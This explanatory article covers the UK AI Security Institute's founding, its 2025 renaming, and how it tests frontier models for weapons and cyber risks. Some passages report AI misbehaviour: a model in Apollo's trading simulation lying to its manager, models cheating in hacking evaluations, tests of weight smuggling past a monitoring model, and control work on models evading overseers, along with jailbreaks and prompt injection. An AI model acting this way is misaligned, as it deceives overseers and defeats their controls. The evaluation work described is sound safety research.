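# The UK AI Security Institute's shift toward national security work

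## The institute before 2025 and the security bodies around it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the British government. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to find out what the models could help a person do, how well their built-in protections work, and how they behave when acting on their own. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the Labour government gave it its current name and focused its work more on crime and national security. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

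### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Sunak and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce to help the country adopt what ministers called the next generation of safe AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The first progress report by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) recorded that, when he arrived, the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher in frontier AI. On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling Parliament that they wanted to acknowledge its role in evaluating systems that could endanger public safety and global security. This change, like the better-known renaming seventeen months later, shifted the emphasis towards danger.

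In the progress report, Hogarth singled out the dangers of a model good enough at writing software to increase cyber threats and a model good enough at biology to increase biological ones. Three of the first seven members of his advisory board came from the national security side of government: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano and a practising family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard.

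Sunak announced the permanent body on 26 October 2023. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that criminals could use it for cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that in the most unlikely but extreme case people could lose control of it altogether. He argued that the state should do the testing because companies should not mark their own homework and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also refused to rush into regulation because he thought nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

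A week later he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre of the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. According to the UK government, they agreed that substantial risks could come from intentional misuse or unintended problems of control, and were especially worried about cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation. Hogarth (2024) reported three months later in *AI Safety Institute* that nine AI companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.

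The government launched the institute on 2 November, the last day of the summit. In a press release that day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it confirmed that Hogarth would stay as chair and that his advisory board would carry over. The institute kept the taskforce's safety research and testing. The taskforce's work on finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities stayed in the department as policy work, as Markson (2023) noted in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

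### The remit of November 2023

Its mission, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advanced quickly and in ways nobody had expected. The department (DSIT for short) gave it three functions: to test advanced AI systems, to do basic research on making them safe, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Early tests would probably cover four areas:

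- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with legitimate uses that could also help someone do harm, for example in cyber crime, chemistry, biology, disinformation or the acquisition of weapons;
- societal impacts, such as bias, manipulation, harm to privacy and damage to trust in institutions;
- system safety and security, which included the strength of safeguards (the measures that a developer builds in to stop a model helping with harmful requests);
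- loss of control, where testers would look for the ability to deceive human operators, to make copies of itself or to adapt when people try to intervene.

The department added that the institute would draw on the defence and national security community for expertise. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee on the day of the launch, Donelan (2023) explained why this was a job for the state. She wrote that tests on national security matters need very sensitive knowledge and "could have legal ramifications for private actors". To judge whether a model gives useful instructions for a nerve agent, somebody has to know which answers are right, and a private company has good reason not to want that knowledge on its premises.

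By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and a shorter list of priorities. It chose two workstreams on misuse, meaning harmful use of a model by a person: one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on cyber attacks. It chose these because it thought both carried risks of large-scale harm (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The rest of the programme covered societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards.

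The examples it published that month included work on cyber attacks and biology. Experts at the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyber attack into tasks, from finding a weakness to stealing the data, and scored language models against expert performance on each one. They concluded that the models of the day might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. This was their judgement, since nobody had measured how people performed without a model. The institute's own researchers asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

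Other work had little to do with national security. The researchers asked a language model for careers advice for invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually suggested historian. Apollo Research, an outside partner, built a simulated trading company and gave a model an illegal insider tip. The model traded on it 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager afterwards. The institute warned that this single demonstration did not show how likely such behaviour was in real use.

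When the name changed in 2025, Hogarth said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", in a statement that the trade association ADS reprinted in *UK AI Security Institute established*. Two facts support his claim: weapons and cyber attacks were on the list before the institute existed, and the board included spies and security officials. But the early work also included the careers test and research on models that deceive the people in charge of them. The institute's early remit was broad, with security as its largest single strand, at least judging by the risks its founders named first.

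### A research body without powers

AISI cannot approve or ban a model. DSIT said in the founding paper that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. A year into Hogarth's tenure, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. By June 2026 it had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, but still no legal power to make anyone act on its findings.

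Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its release, therefore depends on the developer's consent. British law does not oblige a company to give AISI access to a model. If a company does, AISI's staff test the model and tell the company and the government what they found. The company then decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (November 2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still relied on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. At the start of December 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

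### The British security bodies

GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), Britain's signals intelligence agency, gathers intelligence from communications and other electronic signals and helps protect the government's own systems. Most of this work is secret. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that deals openly with companies and the public. It gives advice on cyber security and helps manage incidents, such as when a company finds an intruder in its network. The UK government's *National Cyber Security Centre* describes the NCSC as "a bridge between industry and government".

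MI5, the domestic intelligence service, counters terrorism and foreign spying inside the country. It too has an arm that advises outsiders, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which the government created in March 2023 to replace a body concerned only with critical national infrastructure. The NPSA's remit is wider and includes businesses and universities, according to MI5's *Protective security*. It is the state's technical authority on physical and personnel security, and its guidance covers insiders, sabotage, unauthorised entry and intellectual property. It works with the NCSC, according to the Security Institute's *National Protective Security Authority*. Roughly, the NCSC covers computers and networks while the NPSA covers people and buildings, though some cases involve both, such as a thief bribing an employee to copy a file.

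The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the Ministry of Defence, including on defence against chemical and biological weapons. The Home Office is the interior ministry, in charge of policing, crime and counter-terrorism policy, and the Home Secretary answers to Parliament for MI5.

The AI Safety Institute was part of DSIT, a civilian department that also handled research funding, technology policy and the digital economy. The institute went to the security bodies for advice and specialist knowledge, but none of them ran it.

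### Safety and security

People who work on AI usually treat unintended harm as a safety problem and harm from an adversary as a security problem. Unintended harm can come from accidents, faulty design or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. For example, a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose is a safety problem, and a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners is a security problem.

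Some problems concern both safety and security. A jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail, exploits a flaw in the model's design, but the person using it is an adversary. In early tests with the firm Faculty AI, the institute found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and that more elaborate methods took a couple of hours. Loss of control also involves both fields. A model that deceives its operators has no foreign power behind it, yet the operators would have to watch it much as a security officer watches an employee who may be disloyal.

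DSIT's 2023 paper defined the two terms differently again. AI safety meant preventing harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", so a terrorist using a model to plan an attack was a safety matter. AI security meant only protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. Both were in the institute's scope. By February 2025 the UK government was using "security" for the risk that people would use AI to make weapons, attack computer networks and commit crimes. Its definitions of fifteen months earlier had put nearly all of this under safety.

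### Protecting the public and protecting the developer

This matters because "security" now covers two jobs that need different people and different methods.

One aim is to protect the public from what a model can do. For example, testers might find before release that a new model will guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen. They would tell the developer, who would strengthen the safeguards. The adversary here is a user of the model, and the testers question the model, set it tasks and try to get round its defences.

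The other job, usually called developer security, is to protect an AI company's models, secrets, staff and systems from theft, spying and sabotage. For example, a foreign intelligence service might pay an engineer to copy the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever holds the copy can run the model without the developer and can try to remove its safeguards. Questioning the model would not reveal the theft. Vetting staff, limiting who can reach the files, and monitoring the network for large transfers might prevent it. The government had this kind of adversary in mind, though not AI companies in particular, when it set up the NPSA. The Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority* (2023) opens its case with state-sponsored attempts to steal sensitive research from British businesses.

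Safeguards that took months to test offer little protection if someone steals a copy of the model. In 2023, DSIT wrote that determined people could misuse AI systems by breaking safeguards or by "taking advantage of insecure model weights", and it included "the adequacy of cybersecurity measures" among the things to evaluate. When the institute published its priorities three months later, the entry on safeguards covered attempts to get round a model's safety components, but the list had no entry for the theft of weights.

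## The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of ministers, diplomats and military officers. The announcement came three days after an international AI summit in Paris.

### What Kyle announced

In that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples included chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

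In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle put the exclusion more sharply, saying that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that it was not their job to decide what counted as bias or discrimination. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, that two other programmes in his department would deal with bias (Kyle, 2025). The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports work on remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. He did not say that either would test frontier models.

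He also announced two working arrangements. A criminal misuse team inside the institute would do research jointly with the Home Office, starting with ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. (The government had said earlier that month that it would outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised for this.) The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* explains that the team also became concerned with impersonation scams. The second arrangement was a partnership with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research body, to assess what frontier models could do in sciences with both peaceful and military uses. It is hard to tell how much of the partnership was new, because Kyle's letter to Onwurah describes the two bodies as already collaborating closely. He announced no extra money for the institute and no legal powers.

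Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He did not name China, but he fairly clearly had it in mind, since he praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and had opened his speech with the sudden rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Britain would share the test results with its allies but could not discuss them in public. In 2023, by contrast, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world", while allowing for findings too sensitive to share.

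Kyle discussed loss of control in his Munich speech, but the press release does not mention it. He said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. He returned to the point in his letter, where he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, and its warning that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them.

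This difference probably explains some of the early coverage. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok" and had stopped watching for risks to society. His article first appeared the evening before Kyle spoke. Others thought the institute was turning to computer security, though cyber attacks were only one item on Kyle's list. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described a body now dedicated to countering AI cyber threats, and TechRadar's headline was *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

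### The remits of 2023 and 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025 (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025), is a better guide to what changed than the ministerial statements. It describes teams, experiments and plans, while the statements mostly list dangers. However, the institute left out the details of its work on chemistry and biology and said that it could not publish the full scope of its methods.

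The table sets the agenda against the founding paper of November 2023.

| Subject | November 2023 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Minimise surprise to the UK and humanity | Equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks | Reworded |
| Chemistry and biology | Part of "dual-use capabilities" | "Dual-use science" | Kept |
| Cyber attacks | Part of "dual-use capabilities" | "Cyber misuse" | Kept |
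| Safeguards | Part of "system safety and security" | "Safeguard analysis" | Kept |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control" | "Autonomous systems", "control" and "alignment" | Kept, reworded |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Under both misuse and societal impacts | "Human influence" | Kept, reworded |
| Effects on society at large | Democracy and trust in institutions | "Societal resilience": jobs, markets, infrastructure, overreliance on AI | Reworded and widened |
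| Fraud and other ordinary crime | Cyber crime only | "Criminal misuse" | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of "societal impacts" | No entry | Dropped |
| Privacy | Part of "societal impacts" | No entry | Dropped |
| Developers' own cyber security | "Adequacy of cybersecurity measures" | Tests of whether a model could steal weights | Narrowed |

Loss of control, which the press release left out, takes up a large part of the agenda. The autonomous systems team had built a set of 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one of them, the model had to smuggle out a set of model weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. The control team worked on ways to monitor and restrict a model that might be trying to evade its overseers, focusing on models that AI companies use inside their own systems. The alignment team was looking for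 mathematical guarantees that a system would stay honest even after it had become more capable than people. These risks could arise without a criminal or a foreign spy, and the work on them would have fitted under the old name. The institute also still called itself the largest government team working on "AI safety and security research".

The institute also continued to research society, though with different questions, so Meyer was wrong about risks to society, at least by May. The societal resilience team, which the institute described as a new activity for 2025, would study how far people were coming to depend on AI, how it was affecting the labour market, and whether many AI agents acting at once could destabilise financial markets. The human influence team ran laboratory studies of how well models could persuade and deceive people.

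He was right about bias. The AI Safety Institute had published two studies of it in February 2024. In one, a model gave teenagers different careers advice depending on their parents' wealth. The other repeated earlier research on AI image generators and found that newer models made better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes. Under the 2025 agenda, the human influence team planned to study whether people who ask a model about their health, relationships or career end up better or worse off. Such a study might still reveal a difference between rich and poor users, but the institute was no longer looking for one.

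The institute's criteria for choosing risks help to explain why it dropped bias. In 2025 it gave priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. A model that steers poorer children towards worse-paid jobs causes harm gradually, so it would be unlikely to meet those criteria. The 2023 definition of AI safety was much wider and included social and economic harm to individuals.

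Crime is the clearest addition. LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* pointed out that security and crime were already part of the remit, but the only crime the founding paper named was cyber crime. By May 2025 criminal misuse ranked equally with cyber attacks and dual-use science. The institute described its work on child sexual abuse material, which Kyle had put first, more cautiously, as an emerging area that it was exploring.

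The last row of the table concerns developer security. The institute did some of the work on protecting AI systems from attack that its new name might suggest. Its safeguards team studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with what a model learns from. The institute also planned to test whether an AI system could break into a developer's network and steal model weights, or quietly plant weaknesses in the developer's code. It had no matching line of work on people who might do the same, such as a foreign agent or a bribed engineer.

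### Whether the work changed

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release. He went further in *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to Parliament on the day of his letter to Onwurah, saying that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

The evidence supports the first claim for most of the institute's research. The teams working on weapons, cyber attacks, safeguards and loss of control continued, and some had grown. There is also some evidence that bias had always been marginal. In October 2023, before the institute existed, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* listed bias and discrimination among the wider risks that other international and domestic processes could handle best. The institute may have been moving away from the subject by February 2024. When it published the two bias studies,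 it said its next work on societal impacts would concentrate on psychological effects and on what people come to believe.

The claim about what the institute had "always" done is harder to defend. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test for, and in the launch press release the UK government gave checking training data for bias as an example of what the institute's future tools might do. The institute then studied bias and said it would expand its work on societal impacts. Bias was a small but real part of its work. In the press release announcing the new name, Kyle also said that the work would not change and that a new team would begin work on crime, which rather weakens the first statement.

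The founding paper, by contrast, does not mention freedom of speech. The closest subject it covers is disinformation. Testers were to measure whether a model could help someone run a large disinformation campaign, but nothing in the paper gave the institute a say over what people could post or publish. Kyle was ruling out something the institute had never been asked to do. The most likely explanation is what had happened in Paris that week.

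### Paris, growth and Anthropic

The AI Action Summit in Paris was the latest in the series of meetings that Sunak had begun at Bletchley Park. On 11 February, the American Vice President, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the theme of the first meeting, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry, which the Los Angeles Times reported as a rebuke to Europe in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The BBC led its report with his promise that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship".

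Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States did not, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical detail on global governance and was too weak on national security. Downing Street said "This isn't about the US" and denied that it was following Washington.

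The two governments may well have had opposite objections. In the Law Gazette's reading, Britain found the text too vague, while the Americans gave no reasons but had made clear through Vance that they disliked precautionary regulation. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the British explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The explanation also fits the Munich announcement, since the British government had just complained about the neglect of national security when it put "security" in the name of its AI institute.

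Kyle also spoke about economic growth that week. In January the government had launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to create one of the world's largest clusters of AI companies. In Munich he argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so research into its dangers would speed up its adoption. He assured companies that the institute's tests were "not a barrier to market access". The day before, he had sent Axios a statement saying that Britain needed to "supercharge, not suppress" AI.

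On the day of the speech, the government also published an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it on 13 February. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They would also look for ways to support scientific research and start-ups and to secure the supply chain for advanced AI. The agreement was voluntary, had no legal force and did not commit the government to buying anything.

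One paragraph of the memorandum concerned the institute, which would continue its joint research with Anthropic on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT was therefore testing Anthropic's models for danger while planning to use them in public services. Anthropic later announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, beginning with advice for people looking for work. This gave the department a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose cooperation the institute already needed, though it does not show that anyone softened a test.

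### Stated reasons and suspected motives

Ministers gave three reasons for the new name: it described the institute's work better and matched what the public would expect, the dangers to national security were growing, and dealing with those dangers would help the economy. Kyle offered no evidence of what the public expected. The claim that the dangers were growing had the most evidence behind it. Kyle told the Munich audience that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that the institute's testers had found a way round the safeguards of every model they tried. These findings are a good argument for the research but a weaker one for renaming the institute, because it had produced them as the AI Safety Institute.

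Many commentators thought the real motive had to do with US politics. Meyer thought the change seemed to be part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Donald Trump, who had returned to the presidency in January and quickly revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Axios learned of the new name from unnamed sources a day before the announcement and reported it alongside Vance's remarks. Infosecurity Magazine saw the refusal to sign in Paris as the first indication of a change of strategy.

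The evidence for this view is mostly timing, which is ambiguous. Vance, the American Vice President, spoke only three days before Kyle, and the government is unlikely to have devised a new team with the Home Office and a partnership with Dstl in response to a speech that week. But Trump had won his election in November, which left plenty of time to think about what his administration would want to hear. The line about freedom of speech is stronger evidence. It had no basis in the institute's work, and it addressed a complaint about censorship that Vance had just made in public. It seems meant for an American audience, though it could also have been meant for British critics with the same worry.

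The word "safety" was losing favour in Washington before Trump took office. Axios reported that a bill to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability had cleared a congressional committee with bipartisan support in 2024, and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, intended to reintroduce it. Members of Congress had also been looking to rename the American AI Safety Institute.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, took the Dstl partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence (AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*). The government had announced a narrower role for Dstl, which was to help assess the risks of the models.

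The best evidence of American influence concerns a different decision, the delay of a planned AI bill. *'No hard proposals' UK bill was delayed by Trump re-election* (Courea, 2025), published in the Guardian on 25 February, reported that ministers had put off the bill because they wanted to align themselves with the Trump administration. Three Labour sources told Courea that the bill, which ministers had hoped to publish before Christmas, would not reach Parliament before the summer. Other outlets soon carried the story, but TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* relied on the Guardian's sources, and City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* also cited three Labour sources, so the reports should probably count as one piece of evidence. They make it more plausible that ministers had Washington in mind when they chose the new name, but they don't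 show that they did.

The bill's delay affected the institute more directly than the renaming did. According to City AM, the bill was meant to require AI companies to submit their large language models to the institute for testing. Without it, the institute still needed each company's permission to test its models.

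## How the institute tests models for national security risks

AISI can begin testing a model once the company that made it gives permission. In spring 2026, Anthropic let AISI test Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public, fearing that people would use it to find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May.

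AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes how the institute runs such tests, though some details have probably changed since.

### From access to results

The public version of a chatbot refuses many of the questions that testers need to ask, so AISI wants a second version that the developer has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It also wants to switch the developer's safety filters on and off, and to give the model extra training on particular tasks. Testers use the unrestricted version to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the public version to learn how hard it is to make them fail.

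The developer's engineers talk to the testers before and during the work and share the results of their own tests. However, AISI's researchers are not told how companies train and build their top models, according to The Indian Express. AISI also withholds some things from the developer. It wants companies to promise not to log its questions, presumably because logged questions could end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test.

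AISI then chooses which dangers to test for. It gives priority to those that could do the most harm, especially where the government knows things that outsiders do not and where nobody else is already doing the work. For each danger, staff work out how a person could use a model's answers to cause real damage. They ask the kind of questions a beginner would ask if beginners are the concern, and put more effort into getting the best possible performance out of the model if the concern is a well-funded group. This planning often requires secret information about particular groups and their methods.

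Ideally, staff would also decide in advance which results would count as dangerous and what to do if a model produced one. AISI had only begun to set such thresholds in 2024.

AISI staff write the tests, scoring rules and a draft report before they receive the model, and senior researchers and outside advisers review the plan. This makes it harder to reinterpret a result after seeing it. It also saves time when a release is only days away, which helps explain how AISI could publish so soon after the Mythos announcement.

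In the 2024 plan, testing had three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days. A language model marks the answers using a marking scheme that experts have written, and AISI checks its marks against those of human experts.
- If the automated results suggest a worrying jump in ability, specialists question the model by hand and look for better ways to draw out what it can do. This takes one or two weeks.
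- For the most serious cases, experts examine the model at length. AISI may also run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others use only existing tools such as internet search. This can take several weeks.

At every tier, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that completes a task clearly has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed with better prompts or software. AISI acknowledged that it was a long way from being able to claim it had found the upper limit of what a model could do.

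AISI gives its results to the developer, ideally before the model is released. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. AISI also works with the security agencies to prepare for new threats. At the time of an article in The Indian Express, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also Keir Starmer's AI adviser, which gave the institute direct access to the Prime Minister. AISI publishes blog posts, research papers and occasional summaries for the public.

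AISI may not share everything it learns about a model with the developer. In 2024, the institute was still working out how to tell companies about findings relevant to national security. It wanted to give them enough information to fix a problem without revealing its whole method.

### How much stays secret

There does not seem to be a published figure for the share of results that AISI withholds. The New York Times reported that the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies, but did not estimate how much.

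After AISI had tested OpenAI's o1 model, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that it had published two detailed evaluations but had tested 22 models without naming them. The comparison is rough, because the 22 may have been part of a single large experiment on safeguards and may not each have had a full report. AISI has published much more since. In December 2025 it released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined the results of two years of testing. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* noted that these results were aggregated to show broad trends, so they are of limited use to a reader who wants to know how one company's model performed.

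Unpublished results are not necessarily classified. In 2024 AISI said it handled its tests under the government's rules for commercially sensitive information, with extra measures of its own. It limited each group of staff to a named list and gave code names to every major AI company and every pre-release test. The information withheld from the public therefore includes both companies' trade secrets and information about weapons or adversaries. AISI has not said how much falls into each category.

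AISI publishes the number of steps that a named model completed in a simulated cyber attack. It publishes less detail about models' strengths in chemistry and biology, where a precise account could help someone choose which one to misuse. Outsiders can therefore judge the risk of hacking better than the risk of biological weapons, even though AISI treats both as priorities.

### Chemistry and biology

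The simplest tests are written questions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its questions to people with doctorates or similar professional experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The scores are probably low because the questions cover many topics and a specialist usually knows one part of a field well. Models first matched the experts in 2024. By the end of 2025 they were outscoring the experts by up to 60% in some areas, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and their lead was larger in biology than in chemistry.

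Someone can know the theory and still fail in the laboratory, so AISI also tests whether models can help with practical work. In one test, models must write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In late 2024 AISI saw the first models whose protocols its assessors judged accurate, and later work showed that people could carry them out in a laboratory. In another test, models must work out why an experiment has gone wrong. The best models were up to 90% better at this than human experts.

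These skills matter because a beginner would normally need an experienced colleague's help with troubleshooting. AISI has also studied beginners directly, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that novices in these internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help. Models could also help design plasmids, the small loops of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells, and might cut the work from weeks to days. AISI concluded that some of the barriers that had limited risky research to specialists were eroding.

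This is good evidence that models can teach laboratory skills, but weaker evidence that they can help someone make a weapon. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make one, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. A weapon also takes materials, equipment and a means of spreading the agent. The novice studies were internal, so they are hard for outsiders to check.

AISI published two studies of specialised biological models on the same day in October 2026. One examined protein models whose weights anyone can download. Removing dangerous material from the training data worked as a safeguard, but someone might be able to undo it by training the model further. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. If they can do this reliably, restricting access to the original tools will give less protection.

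### Hacking tasks and simulated attacks

AISI tests individual hacking skills with capture-the-flag tasks, where a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to reach a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Software can check whether the model found it. In July 2026 AISI had 96 of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest, the expert tasks, generally require more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

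A real attacker has to combine many such skills, often over days or weeks. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in.

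An attempt counts as a complete solution only if the model finishes all 32 steps. If it stops earlier, AISI records how far it got. Each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI also has a range called "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

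The table gives the number of complete solutions in AISI's tests up to May 2026.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. With only ten attempts, the rise from three solutions to six could partly be luck. The first solution of each range is firmer evidence, because no earlier model had managed one.

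The two versions of Mythos Preview also show a problem with testing before release. Developers keep improving a model under the same name, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warned that a later version can noticeably change the assessment. A test of one version may therefore be out of date by the time the public or a selected customer gets the next one.

### What an undefended network cannot show

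Neither range had security staff who could notice the intruder and disconnect a machine, or defensive software of the kind that many companies use. Setting off an alarm also did not count against the model. A model that succeeds on these ranges may therefore not get far against a defended network.

AISI concluded from this only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one. Because AISI gave the model access at the start, the results also do not show how well it can break in from outside. On the "Cooling Tower" range, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial machinery.

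Sceptics have gone further and argued that Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several hacking benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is not very reassuring on its own, since OpenAI may have had good safeguards or attackers may have needed more time. But it is a fair objection to treating a score on a cyber range as a forecast of damage.

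AISI's results could also be too low. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. Cheating could make the results too high. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and if testers miss a case, a model may get credit for a skill it did not use. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, which would make solving one much stronger evidence of what a model could do on a real network.

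### How quickly the models are improving

AISI also estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Its staff timed experts on just over a third of the narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which they call its time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

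AISI fits a curve to the results of the best models over time to estimate how long the time horizon takes to double. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, the latter measured from late 2024. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so it would nearly triple each year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second.

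Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The estimates depend on a small number of models, but not heavily on any single one. When AISI left out each model in turn, its February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. This supports AISI's estimate, though writing software and breaking into it are different skills.

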